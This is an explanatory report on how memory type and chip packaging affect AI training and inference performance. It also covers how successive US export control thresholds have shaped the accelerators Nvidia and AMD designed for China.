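Training runs on batches that can contain millions of tokens, so the chip uses each weight many times after reading it. Each token takes about six operations per weight, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The chip's arithmetic speed, rather than its memory bandwidth, therefore limits the main calculations. Slow memory still delays the simpler calculations between them, which perform few operations per byte, and the weight update at the end of each training step. But even with GDDR7, a chip can read 96 GB in 53 milliseconds, while a step of a large training run usually takes seconds.

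Memory capacity is a bigger problem. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes per parameter, for the weights, the corrections to them and a running record of past corrections. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1.12 TB, or twelve 96 GB chips, before counting intermediate results.

Those chips have to exchange data quickly. For training models of this size or larger, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends servers with NVLink and at least eight H100s, because tensor parallelism splits every layer across the chips, which then have to combine their results several times per layer. If eight H100s split a model shaped like Llama 3.1 70B, each has to send roughly 9 MB per training token. Over NVLink, at 450 GB/s each way, that takes about 20 microseconds, compared with at least 53 microseconds for the arithmetic. A 16-lane PCI Express 6.0 connection would need 72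 microseconds, so the chips would spend more time exchanging data than calculating.

In a larger cluster, many groups of eight chips train copies of the model on different data and combine their corrections after each step. If each step covers 4 million tokens, 1,000 H100s take about 1.7 seconds to do the arithmetic and about 0.7 seconds to exchange corrections between servers, at 50 GB/s each way per chip. With 8,000 H100s, the arithmetic takes 0.2 seconds, but the exchange still takes 0.7 seconds. At that scale, the network limits training speed unless the developer uses larger batches or divides the model differently.

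Memory bandwidth is seldom the main constraint in this kind of training. Memory capacity and the links within the server matter first. After that, arithmetic speed is the limit in a well-connected cluster of moderate size, and the network is the limit in a very large one.

Reinforcement learning is an exception. In this stage of training, the model writes many answers to each problem, and the developer rewards the better ones. Writing these answers involves decode, so it needs bandwidth just as running a finished model does. IFP argued that reinforcement learning and the use of models to generate training data had made inference chips critical to developing frontier models.

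### What recent tests have measured

The 2026 tests give only indirect evidence of how GDDR compares with HBM. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) compared graphics cards, all with GDDR7, running Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, at 4 bits per weight. Across comparable workloads, the RTX 5090 produced 3.5 to 4.6 times as many tokens per second as the RTX 5060 Ti. This fits the roofline model, since the 5090 has four times the bandwidth, but it also has more than four times as many arithmetic units, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of bandwidth. Doubling the context length roughly halved the output rate, which suggests that stored context slows such cards considerably.

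The effect of HBM bandwidth is hard to isolate by comparing chips. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) tested Nvidia's B200 and B300, which have the same memory bandwidth. Running Llama 3 70B on eight chips in Lenovo servers, the B200s produced 11,000 to 11,200 tokens per second and the newer B300s 8,700 to 9,000. According to the paper, the B300 still lacked production software, so software alone can apparently change results by about a quarter. Chips that differ only in memory are also hard to find. The H100 and H200 in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) differ in power limit and peak arithmetic speed as well as memory.

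The graphics-card and Blackwell tests used different models and numbers of chips, so the ratio of their results is not useful. The best estimate of the gap in decode performance is still the ratio of bandwidths, which is about 2.2 between the GDDR7 and four-stack chips.

### Rubin CPX, a chip with simple packaging for prefill

Nvidia itself planned to sell a data-centre chip with little bandwidth, for customers who could buy anything it made. In September 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced the Rubin CPX, a single-die processor with 128 GB of GDDR7, due at the end of 2026. It was to handle prefill for very long prompts, while Nvidia's standard Rubin chips did the decoding. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compared the two:

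| | Rubin CPX | Rubin R200 |
|---|---|---|
| Package | Ordinary flip-chip, one processor die | Advanced, two processor dies |
| Memory | 128 GB GDDR7 | 288 GB HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 TB/s | 20.5 TB/s |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic (operations per second) | 20,000 trillion | 33,300 trillion |
| Link to other chips, each way | About 1 Tb/s (PCI Express) | 14.4 Tb/s (NVLink) |

The CPX would have had 60 per cent of the R200's arithmetic speed but a tenth of its bandwidth. To reach its peak speed, it would have had to perform about 10,000 operations for each byte it read from memory. With 4-bit weights, each token in a prompt requires four operations per byte of weights, so the chip would have had to process about 2,500 tokens at a time. Long documents and software projects easily contain that many. Patel and colleagues estimated that the memory would cost a fifth as much as the R200's.

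They also explained how the chip could work without NVLink. DeepSeek V3 takes 335 GB at 4 bits per weight, too much for one CPX, but an operator can put successive layers on different chips and pass the results from one to the next. Each transfer is only about 7 kB per token. The PCI Express link could carry 18.3 million tokens per second, far more than the chip's maximum of 268,000. However, the first token of the answer takes longer to arrive, because the prompt has to pass through one chip after another.

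Nvidia dropped this design before its planned release. In March 2026 Buck told reporters, "we've pulled CPX", and said the company wanted to concentrate on faster decode that year. It planned to use chips from Groq for this, which keep data in very fast memory on the processor die. He still called the CPX a good idea but said existing processors were sufficient for prefill.

According to 李, in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Nvidia had later restarted the Rubin CPX project with 168 GB of HBM4 and planned to begin production in early 2027. Schilling, in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7*, also reported the switch from GDDR7 to HBM4. Kuo's report says the new version will also have NVLink, at 1 to 1.5 TB/s compared with 3.6 TB/s on the standard Rubin. Nvidia has not announced this version, but if Kuo is right, it will need advanced packaging after all.

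Nvidia's original plan is still good evidence that a simple package can suit prefill. But Nvidia meant to sell the chip for use alongside chips with HBM, so the plan is weaker evidence that anyone would choose such a chip for a whole AI service.

### Which uses a packaging limit slows most

Lower bandwidth greatly lengthens a user's wait for a reasoning model's answer, because the model may write thousands of tokens of working first. At the maximum generation speeds for the 70-billion-parameter model, 20,000 tokens take about 3 minutes with eight HBM3E stacks, 6 minutes with four and 13 minutes with GDDR7.

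Agents carry out tasks over many steps, and their context grows as they work. Buck described a coming tier of agents with 400,000 to 500,000 tokens of context and speeds of around 1,000 tokens per second. In a model built like Llama 3.1 70B, storing 400,000 tokens of context would take 66 GB, almost as much as the weights. The chip would have to read nearly twice as much data for each new token, so the GDDR7 ceiling would fall from 26 tokens per second to 13. The weights and context together would also no longer fit in 96 GB, so the operator would need more chips even for one user.

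Agents also read a lot of input, including files, web pages and the output of other programs. Kuo estimated that processing input and building the stored context make up more than half of all inference work. A buyer with both kinds of chip could use the GDDR7 chips for that stage and keep the HBM chips for decode. Data centres at the top of the market are starting to divide work this way. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia and Cerebras announced a system in which Nvidia's GB300 racks process prompts and Cerebras's wafer-sized chips generate the answers. A buyer with only GDDR7 chips would have to use them for both stages.

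Reinforcement learning is affected in the same way when the model writes long answers, though a developer can spread the answers over many chips because they don't depend on one another. Slow links between chips hurt ordinary training more than slow memory does, so a GDDR7 chip without NVLink is a poor choice for training mainly because of the missing NVLink.

Lower bandwidth has the least effect on jobs with long inputs and short outputs, such as sorting documents or checking them for particular content. In the earlier example, a 10,000-token prompt takes 1.4 seconds to process with either GDDR7 or four HBM3E stacks. A ten-token reply then adds 0.4 seconds with GDDR7 and 0.2 seconds with HBM.

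## What do US export rules measure, and where does packaging count?

US export rules have limited arithmetic speed, arithmetic speed per unit of silicon area and, at times, bandwidth, so simpler packaging helps an exporter only if it lowers one of those numbers. Leaving out HBM did not help a chip meet the rules of October 2022 and October 2023, but it directly helped meet the limits of April 2025. Removing one of two dies halves a chip's measured computing power, but the one-die B30A would fall in the same tier as the B300.

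The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers these rules. Entry 3A090 on its control list describes advanced AI chips, and an exporter needs a licence to send a chip that fits the description to China or certain other countries. A separate policy governs how BIS reviews licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it normally refuses them, and under case-by-case review it weighs each one. Some of the limits below determine whether an exporter needs a licence, while others affect only the review.

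### October 2022: computing power and external links

BIS published its first limits on AI chips on 7 October 2022. A chip fell under 3A090 only if it reached two thresholds at once:

- computing power of 4,800, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation
- 600 GB/s of traffic to and from other chips, counting both directions

Nvidia's A100 needed a licence because it could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992 when 312 is multiplied by the bit length of 16, and had 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. The A800, a version of the A100 with NVLink slowed to 400 GB/s, had the same arithmetic speed but did not need a licence.

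The link test left out traffic to and from volatile memory, which includes both HBM and GDDR, so replacing HBM or removing some of the stacks would not have lowered a chip's measured bandwidth. Links between dies in the same package probably didn't count either, since the test covered a circuit's inputs and outputs and the regulations treat a multichip package as a kind of integrated circuit. On that reading, a company could have put any number of dies in one package as long as the external links stayed below 600 GB/s. The 2022 rule gave designers a reason to slow the external links, which depend least on packaging, and keep the package unchanged.

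### October 2023: TPP and performance density

A year later, BIS dropped the link test from 3A090, explaining in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the 2022 limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". It kept a link test, at 150 GB/s, only in 3A991, which has much lighter controls.

The new thresholds use two measures. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

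TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units in the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, so TPP is the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the larger input to the multiplication. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. Datasheets often list a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but TPP uses the ordinary "dense" speed.

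The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

The applicable area is the total area of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon. Leading foundries use these transistors in nearly all processes at 16 nanometres and below.

For a package with several dies, the exporter adds up the TPP of every processing unit and divides by the combined area of the dies that count. A logic die counts even if it does no arithmetic, and so do any disabled parts of a die. DRAM dies don't count because they are memory. A plain silicon interposer doesn't count because it has no transistors. The division into tiers is as follows:

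| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a (upper) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a (upper) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b (lower) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b (lower) | 1,600 or more, and below the upper tier | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Under the 2023 rule, exporters could send lower-tier chips to China without a licence if they first notified BIS and it raised no objection within 25 days. The rule also excluded chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

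BIS added performance density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a company splits an 800 mm² design with a TPP of 16,000 into four equal dies and packages each separately. Each 200 mm² die has a TPP of 4,000, but its density is still 4,000 ÷ 200 = 20, so all four chips stay in the upper tier.

Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, so simple packaging does not exempt a fast die. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with graphics memory and an ordinary substrate, can do about 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is about 5,300, which puts it in the upper tier. The H20 has HBM but falls outside both tiers, because its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368 and its 814 mm² die gives it a density of 2.9.

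### Removing one of two dies

If a package holds *n* identical dies, each with TPP *T* and area *A*, the number of dies cancels out of the density:

performance density = (n × T) ÷ (n × A) = T ÷ A

Taking one die out of a two-die package therefore halves its TPP and leaves its density unchanged. The dense speeds that manufacturers advertise give these TPP values:

- Nvidia H200: about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second × 16 = about 15,800
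- AMD MI325X: about 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second × 16 = about 20,800
- Nvidia B300: about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second × 4 = about 60,000
- B30A, with one B300 die: about 7,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second × 4 = about 30,000

Nvidia has said its Blackwell dies are at the reticle limit, so the areas for the B300 and B30A below assume about 800 mm² per die.

| | H200 | MI325X | B300 | B30A |
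|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,800 | 20,800 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Applicable die area | 814 mm² | About 2,400 mm² | About 1,600 mm² | About 800 mm² |
| Performance density | 19 | 8.7 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| October 2023 tier | Upper | Upper | Upper | Upper |

The B30A is in the upper tier on both tests, with a TPP more than six times the 4,800 threshold and a density more than six times the 5.92 threshold. To leave 3A090 by shrinking the die alone, Nvidia would have to cut its TPP below 1,600. At a density of 37.5, that leaves 43 mm² of silicon, about a twentieth of one die. Disabling arithmetic circuits works better because the unused silicon still counts as area.

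The MI325X shows how a package can lower performance density by holding more silicon. It has eight arithmetic dies of about 115 mm² each, on top of four dies of about 370 mm² each that handle memory traffic and links. All twelve use non-planar transistors, so they all count toward the applicable area. Without the four lower dies, the density would be about 23 instead of 8.7. But extra silicon can't help a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, because density doesn't matter at that level. Below it, a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap dies from an old planar process, because their area doesn't count.

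### December 2024: HBM sold separately

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to HBM itself, in a new paragraph, 3A090.c. This rule measures the memory's bandwidth relative to its size:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack or its package in mm²

HBM with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per mm² needs an export licence. An HBM3E stack about 11 mm square carries 1,024 GB/s, or roughly 8.5 GB/s per mm². A GDDR7 chip at 28 Gb/s per wire carries 112 GB/s in a 12 by 14 mm package, or about 0.7 GB/s per mm². SPHBM4, the new type of HBM for ordinary substrates, would also be far above the threshold because it has the bandwidth of HBM4 in a similar area.

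Under BIS rules, the HBM control doesn't cover packages that combine memory with a processor if their dominant function is processing. The exporter instead applies the TPP and density tests to the whole chip. HBM attached only to a control-interface die still counts as HBM, so a supplier can't avoid the control by adding token logic.

As a result, a Chinese company designing its own accelerator could not freely import HBM3E stacks, but at the end of 2024 it could still buy an H20 containing the same kind of memory. The rule did not affect how foreign companies chose to package chips for China. It mattered much more to Chinese chip makers, who had to find the memory before they could use advanced packaging.

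### April 2025: memory bandwidth becomes a limit

In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the US government had begun requiring a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government imposed it by letter, which lets BIS add a requirement for a particular company without publishing a rule, so the numerical limits come from reports of what the letters contained. A chip reportedly needed a licence if it reached any of these:

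- 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth
- 1,700 GB/s for the two combined

These limits give designers the strongest incentive to use simpler packaging. One HBM3E stack at 1,024 GB/s stays under the memory limit, but two do not. With GDDR7 at 28 Gb/s per wire, a designer can use twelve chips, which provide 1,344 GB/s in total. Graphics memory on an ordinary substrate can therefore provide more bandwidth than a single HBM stack, which would need an interposer.

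The combined limit also restricts fast external links. The RTX 6000D's 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth leaves about 300 GB/s for all other connections. That is enough for a 16-lane PCI Express 5.0 link, which uses about 128 GB/s counting both directions, but too little for the H100's 900 GB/s of NVLink.

The earlier thresholds still applied after the letters. A chip with slow memory could still need a licence because of its TPP or performance density, so simpler packaging avoided the licence requirement only if the die already complied with those thresholds.

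### January 2026: case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips

From 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some license applications for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It did not change which chips fall under 3A090. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s, but performance density is not a criterion.

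BIS named the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that meet the limits. The H200 has 4,800 GB/s of bandwidth and is well below both limits. The MI325X has 6,000 GB/s, and AMD's more exact speed of 1,307.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second gives it a TPP of 20,918, just 82 below the limit. The B300 exceeds both limits. The B30A, with about 4,000 GB/s, meets the bandwidth limit but not the TPP limit, so applications to sell it to China would still face a presumption of denial.

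The B30A is over the limit only because the rule counts a chip's highest TPP, which for the B30A comes from its very fast 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, a B300 can do about 4,500 trillion operations per second, so one die would have a TPP of about 18,000 and fall under the limit. Half of a B200 would qualify on performance, because the B200 does only about 9,000 to 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. One of its dies would have a TPP of 18,000 to 20,000 and about 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Removing a die from a B200 would therefore change how BIS reviews the chip, though the exporter would still need a licence.

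However, the other conditions make it hard to sell a chip designed only for China this way. BIS requires the product to have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. It also caps the total TPP of a product's shipments to China and Macau at half the total TPP the company has shipped of the same product for use in the United States, so a chip with no US customers would have an allowance of zero. Exporters must also show that the sales won't delay US orders or divert foundry capacity from US users.

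The limit on total DRAM bandwidth counts both HBM inside the package and GDDR on the board, so it applies regardless of memory type. Six HBM3E stacks at 1,024 GB/s each total 6,144 GB/s and would pass, but seven would not. Three HBM4 stacks at 2,048 GB/s each would also pass. A designer whose accelerator slightly exceeds the limit can remove a stack or slow the memory down and still use HBM. The rules don't limit memory capacity, but the applicant has to report how much DRAM is in the package.

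Links between dies do not count against a limit. Applicants must report "interconnect bandwidth", but BIS excludes connections to other circuits in the same package from that figure and sets no maximum for the rest. Using a slower link between two dies or removing NVLink therefore doesn't help a chip meet the limits. If a processor reaches memory through a neighbouring die in the same package, that traffic must count as DRAM bandwidth, because it isn't part of the interconnect figure. Data that arrives from another package's memory over an external link can count as interconnect bandwidth instead, which is not subject to the 6,500 GB/s limit on DRAM bandwidth.

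An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the performance of the chips in each shipment, although it may test a sample. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip packaged by TSMC in Taiwan has to go to the United States before it can go to China. The laboratory checks TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of DRAM in the package. It doesn't have to identify the type of packaging, such as CoWoS-S or CoWoS-L.

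### What packaging firms have to confirm

BIS's rule for foundries and packaging firms, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), deals with packaging more directly. It addresses the problem that a foundry can measure the die it makes but may not know how many of those dies end up in the finished chip if another company does the packaging.

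Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. A customer could keep each die just under that number and hire a packaging firm to combine them, so that two dies with 49 billion transistors each made a chip with 98 billion. BIS also concluded that even some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could reach the 3A090 thresholds, and that customers might misstate what their designs could do. Foundries could not always check these claims, because performance is hard to judge from design files and contracts sometimes barred foundries from analysing them.

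BIS responded with a presumption. Foundries and packaging firms must treat a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better as an upper-tier chip for data centres, whatever the customer says about its speed. They can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The designer is on a list that BIS has approved, or meets the rule's criteria for an authorised designer.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and confirms that the transistor count is low enough.
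- A packaging firm on a BIS-approved list does the packaging and confirms the count.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors for the final package, counted across all its dies, and firms have to attest to the count. The H100 has 80 billion on 814 mm², so 30 billion would take up about 300 mm² on the same manufacturing process. If the firm also attests that the package contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

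This is the clearest advantage any of the rules gives a package without HBM, but it is small. Raising the limit from 30 to 40 billion transistors allows about 100 mm² more die area on the H100's process. Nvidia's GB202 die, which uses GDDR7, has about 92 billion transistors and would be far above every limit. The higher limit mainly helps small and medium-sized chips whose designers lack approved status.

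BIS chose these criteria because firms in the supply chain can check them. A foundry knows which process it used and can work out the transistor count with the packaging firm. But process and transistor count don't precisely measure AI performance. A network processor with 40 billion transistors may be useless for AI, while a well-designed accelerator with fewer might reach a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 5.92.

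### What the rule of 19 November 2026 narrowed

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduced the number of ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a place that needs a licence for advanced AI chips. Transistor counts and the absence of HBM no longer help these designers. According to 이 (2026), in the South Korean trade press report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, they can no longer use confirmation from the foundry itself or from an approved packaging firm. Only the route for approved or authorised designers remains.

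The change applies if the designer, or its ultimate parent company's headquarters, is in one of several country groups that include China and Russia. It also applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the same rule introduced a licence requirement for advanced AI chips. (Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent can still receive chips in those five countries without that licence, if the exporter files reports.)

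A Singaporean company might have a 20-billion-transistor chip made in South Korea and packaged on an ordinary substrate without HBM. Before 19 November, an approved packaging firm could overcome the presumption by confirming the transistor count. Now the company needs approved or authorised status. Otherwise, the foundry and packaging firm must treat its chip as an upper-tier AI processor.

According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from dividing AI chips into pieces below the transistor limit and ordering them from South Korean or Taiwanese foundries. A packaging firm can count the transistors in a package, but it can't know whether the buyer will later use several together. The burden falls partly on smaller designers, who had used the two closed routes most. The rules may also affect packaging firms' business. BIS's approved list has 24 of these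 firms worldwide, including Samsung and five other South Korean companies.

### The 12,000,000 TPP threshold for data centres

The November rule also limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore use chips abroad that they could not have imported.

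Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres count together if their operators link them to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by spreading one connected system over several buildings.

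The licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts providing that much computing power to such customers after the chips arrive. Operators that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social network.

The number of chips that reach 12,000,000 TPP depends on the model:

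- H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760
- MI325X: 12,000,000 ÷ 20,800 = about 577
- B300: 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200
- B30A: 12,000,000 ÷ 30,000 = 400

The 12,000,000 threshold is separate from the limits on individual chips. It applies to the computing power that a data centre outside China provides to the covered customers, and that data centre may hold B300s that BIS would normally refuse to license for export to China.

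Packaging has almost no effect on a data centre's total TPP. Two hundred two-die B300s and 400 one-die B30As have the same total TPP and the same combined memory bandwidth. An upper-tier chip with GDDR7 adds as much TPP as a chip with HBM and the same arithmetic speed, so a data centre using the GDDR7 chips would reach the threshold with the same number of chips but generate text more slowly.

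## Which chips made for China were limited by packaging, and which by other means?

Of the main AI chips that Nvidia and AMD have made or planned for China, only the B30A would have had a simpler package than the chip it was based on, and the US government has never let Nvidia sell it there. For the others, the companies kept the same type of package and slowed the links between chips, reduced arithmetic speed or cut memory. The L20 and the RTX 6000D have graphics memory on an ordinary substrate, as do the unrestricted cards they were based on.

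In the table, R marks a figure from press reports and E marks an estimate. Unmarked figures are manufacturers' specifications or TPP values calculated from their advertised speeds. Chip-to-chip figures are totals for both directions.

| Chip | Processor dies | Package | Memory | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP | Unrestricted counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
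| A800 | 1 | CoWoS-S | 80 GB HBM2E | 2,039 | 400 | 4,992 | A100 |
| H800 | 1 | CoWoS-S | 80 GB HBM3 | 3,350 | 400 | 15,800 | H100 |
| H20 | 1 | CoWoS-S | 96 GB HBM3 | 4,000 | 900 | 2,368 | H100 |
| L20 | 1 | Ordinary substrate | 48 GB GDDR6 | 864 | 64 (PCI Express) | 1,912 | L40 |
| MI308 | Up to 8, on 4 base dies (E) | CoWoS-S (E) | 192 GB HBM3 (R) | 5,300 (R) | Not published | Under 3,840 (E) | MI300X |
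| RTX 6000D | 1 (R) | Ordinary substrate (R) | 84 GB GDDR7 (R) | 1,398 (R) | 128 (PCI Express, E) | Under 2,400 (E) | RTX Pro 6000 |
| RTX Pro 5500 | 1 | Ordinary substrate | 84 GB GDDR7 | 1,398 | 128 (PCI Express, E) | Under 4,800 (E) | RTX Pro 6000 |
| B30A (proposed) | 1 (R) | CoWoS-S (R) | 144 GB HBM3E (R) | 4,000 (E) | NVLink, speed unknown (R) | 30,000 (E) | B300 |
| H200 (sold uncut) | 1 | CoWoS-S | 141 GB HBM3E | 4,800 | 900 | 15,800 | Same chip |

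### Slower links: the A800 and H800

To get under the link threshold of October 2022, Nvidia switched off some of the NVLink connections on its existing chips. Each connection carries 50 GB/s. The A100 has 12 of them and the A800 has eight, while the H100 has 18 and the H800 also has eight. Both China versions kept the original interposer, all of the HBM and full speed in AI arithmetic. (Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.)

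Intel took the same approach in 2023 with its Gaudi 2 accelerator, which has Ethernet ports built into the processor. The China version had 21 ports instead of 24, which lowered its link bandwidth from 600 to 525 GB/s.

Slower links delayed data exchange more than they delayed training. In the earlier example of eight chips training a 70-billion-parameter model, H800s would take about 45 microseconds per token to exchange data, instead of 20. The arithmetic takes longer than that, so software can hide much of the delay by exchanging data while the arithmetic runs. The October 2023 rule put the A800 and H800 in the upper tier with the chips they were based on.

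### Slower arithmetic: the H20, L20 and MI308

With the H20, Nvidia instead restored NVLink to the full 900 GB/s and cut 16-bit arithmetic to 15 per cent of the H100's speed. The memory improved, because the H20 has six working HBM stacks to the H100's five. Relative to its arithmetic speed, the H20 has about eight times the H100's memory bandwidth. It needs just as much advanced packaging as an H100.

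Nvidia limited the L20, released under the same rules, by cutting its arithmetic speed by about a third, not by simplifying its package. The L20 has GDDR6 and no interposer, but its unrestricted counterpart, the L40, has the same 48 GB of GDDR6 and the same 864 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The slower arithmetic lowered the TPP from about 2,900 to 1,912. On a 609 mm² die, that gives a performance density of 3.14, just below the 3.2 at which a licence requirement would have begun.

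Nvidia's gaming cards for China followed the same pattern. *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions*, from HotHardware, compares them with the originals. The RTX 4090D had the same memory as the RTX 4090 but only 456 of its 512 tensor cores, the units that do AI arithmetic, which lowered the TPP from about 5,300 to about 4,700. The RTX 5090D kept all the RTX 5090's cores and memory, but Nvidia lowered its advertised AI speed from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations per second. Those are sparse 4-bit figures, so the TPP is half of 2,375 times 4, or 4,750. Both cards are just under the threshold of 4,800.

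AMD has published little about the MI308. It reportedly has the same HBM capacity and bandwidth as the MI300X, so AMD must have cut its arithmetic performance. The MI300X, like the MI325X, has about 2,400 mm² of silicon that counts toward performance density. A chip with that much area can have a TPP of up to 3,840 and still fall outside both tiers, whereas the H20, with one 814 mm² die, had to keep its TPP below 2,400. The MI308's limit would be lower if AMD left out some of the arithmetic dies, but a more elaborate package would still have let AMD sell a faster chip.

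The H20 and MI308 had generous memory, which became a disadvantage in April 2025, when the US government began to restrict memory bandwidth. heise online names both chips as affected. The L20 was well below the new limits because Nvidia had built it from a graphics card.

*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reported that the US government reversed the H20 ban after three months. In August 2025, according to Blackwood, President Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and described a deal in which Nvidia and AMD would hand over 15 per cent of their Chinese revenue in return for licences. By October, however, Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025).

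### The RTX 6000D

Nvidia developed the RTX 6000D in response to the April 2025 limits. Early reports called it the B40 or RTX Pro 6000D. One Tom's Hardware article treats the RTX 6000D and RTX Pro 6000D as separate products, but their descriptions are so similar that they are probably the same card. In May, Reuters reported that mass production could begin as early as June. Its sources said the card would use GDDR7 instead of HBM and would not use CoWoS. They expected it to cost $6,500 to $8,000, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for the H20.

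Reports disagreed about its memory bandwidth:

- **May 2025, 1.7 to 1.8 TB/s.** This is what the GB202 die provides with all 512 data wires in use. It is also close to the reported limit of 1,700 GB/s on memory and external links combined, so the figure may have come from the rule rather than the card. Either way, it would have been above the limit of 1,400 GB/s for memory alone.
- **July 2025, about 1,100 GB/s.** This came from the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, as relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly preparing RTX 6000D for Chinese market* (2025), which called it "bidirectional" bandwidth. Memory specifications don't normally use that word, and 1,100 GB/s is the reported limit on input and output. DigiTimes may have confused the two.
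- **August 2025, 1,398 GB/s.** Reuters published this figure shortly before Nvidia planned to send out samples.

The August figure is almost certainly right. It is the latest and most exact of the three, and Nvidia lists the same 1,398 GB/s for the RTX Pro 5500, a similar card it introduced a year later.

The reported memory capacity of 84 GB suggests how Nvidia reached a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. That capacity would take 28 chips of 3 GB each, arranged in 14 pairs. Each pair would share 32 data wires, for a total of 448. At 25 Gb/s per wire, the bandwidth would be 448 × 25 ÷ 8 = 1,400 GB/s, and running the wires slightly slower would give 1,398 GB/s.

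Nvidia limited the China version of the RTX Pro 6000 without simplifying its package. The unrestricted card already uses GDDR7 instead of HBM, and Nvidia lists it with 96 GB. For the China version, Nvidia apparently left off two of the 16 pairs of memory chips and slowed down the rest, which cut bandwidth by 22 per cent.

The cut in arithmetic speed was probably much larger. Nvidia advertises about 4,000 trillion sparse 4-bit operations per second for the RTX Pro 6000, which works out to a TPP of about 8,000. The GB202 die measures about 750 mm², and a data-centre chip of that size needs a licence once its TPP reaches 2,400. Nvidia would therefore have had to cut the original's peak speed by at least 70 per cent to sell the RTX 6000D without a licence. In May, heise online doubted that the Trump administration still cared about the older thresholds, but BIS had not withdrawn them.

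Nvidia hoped to sell one to two million RTX 6000D cards by the end of 2025, for more than $10 billion, but Chinese companies showed little interest. According to Reuters' sources, cited in Stan (2026), *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, the companies were waiting for the US government to allow something more powerful. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of both the RTX 6000D and the H20. According to IFP, the stated reason was to promote Chinese chips, but the bans may also have been a way to bargain for the B30A. The US government had no decision to make about the RTX 6000D, because Nvidia had designed it to need no licence.

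### The RTX Pro 5500 and the return of demand

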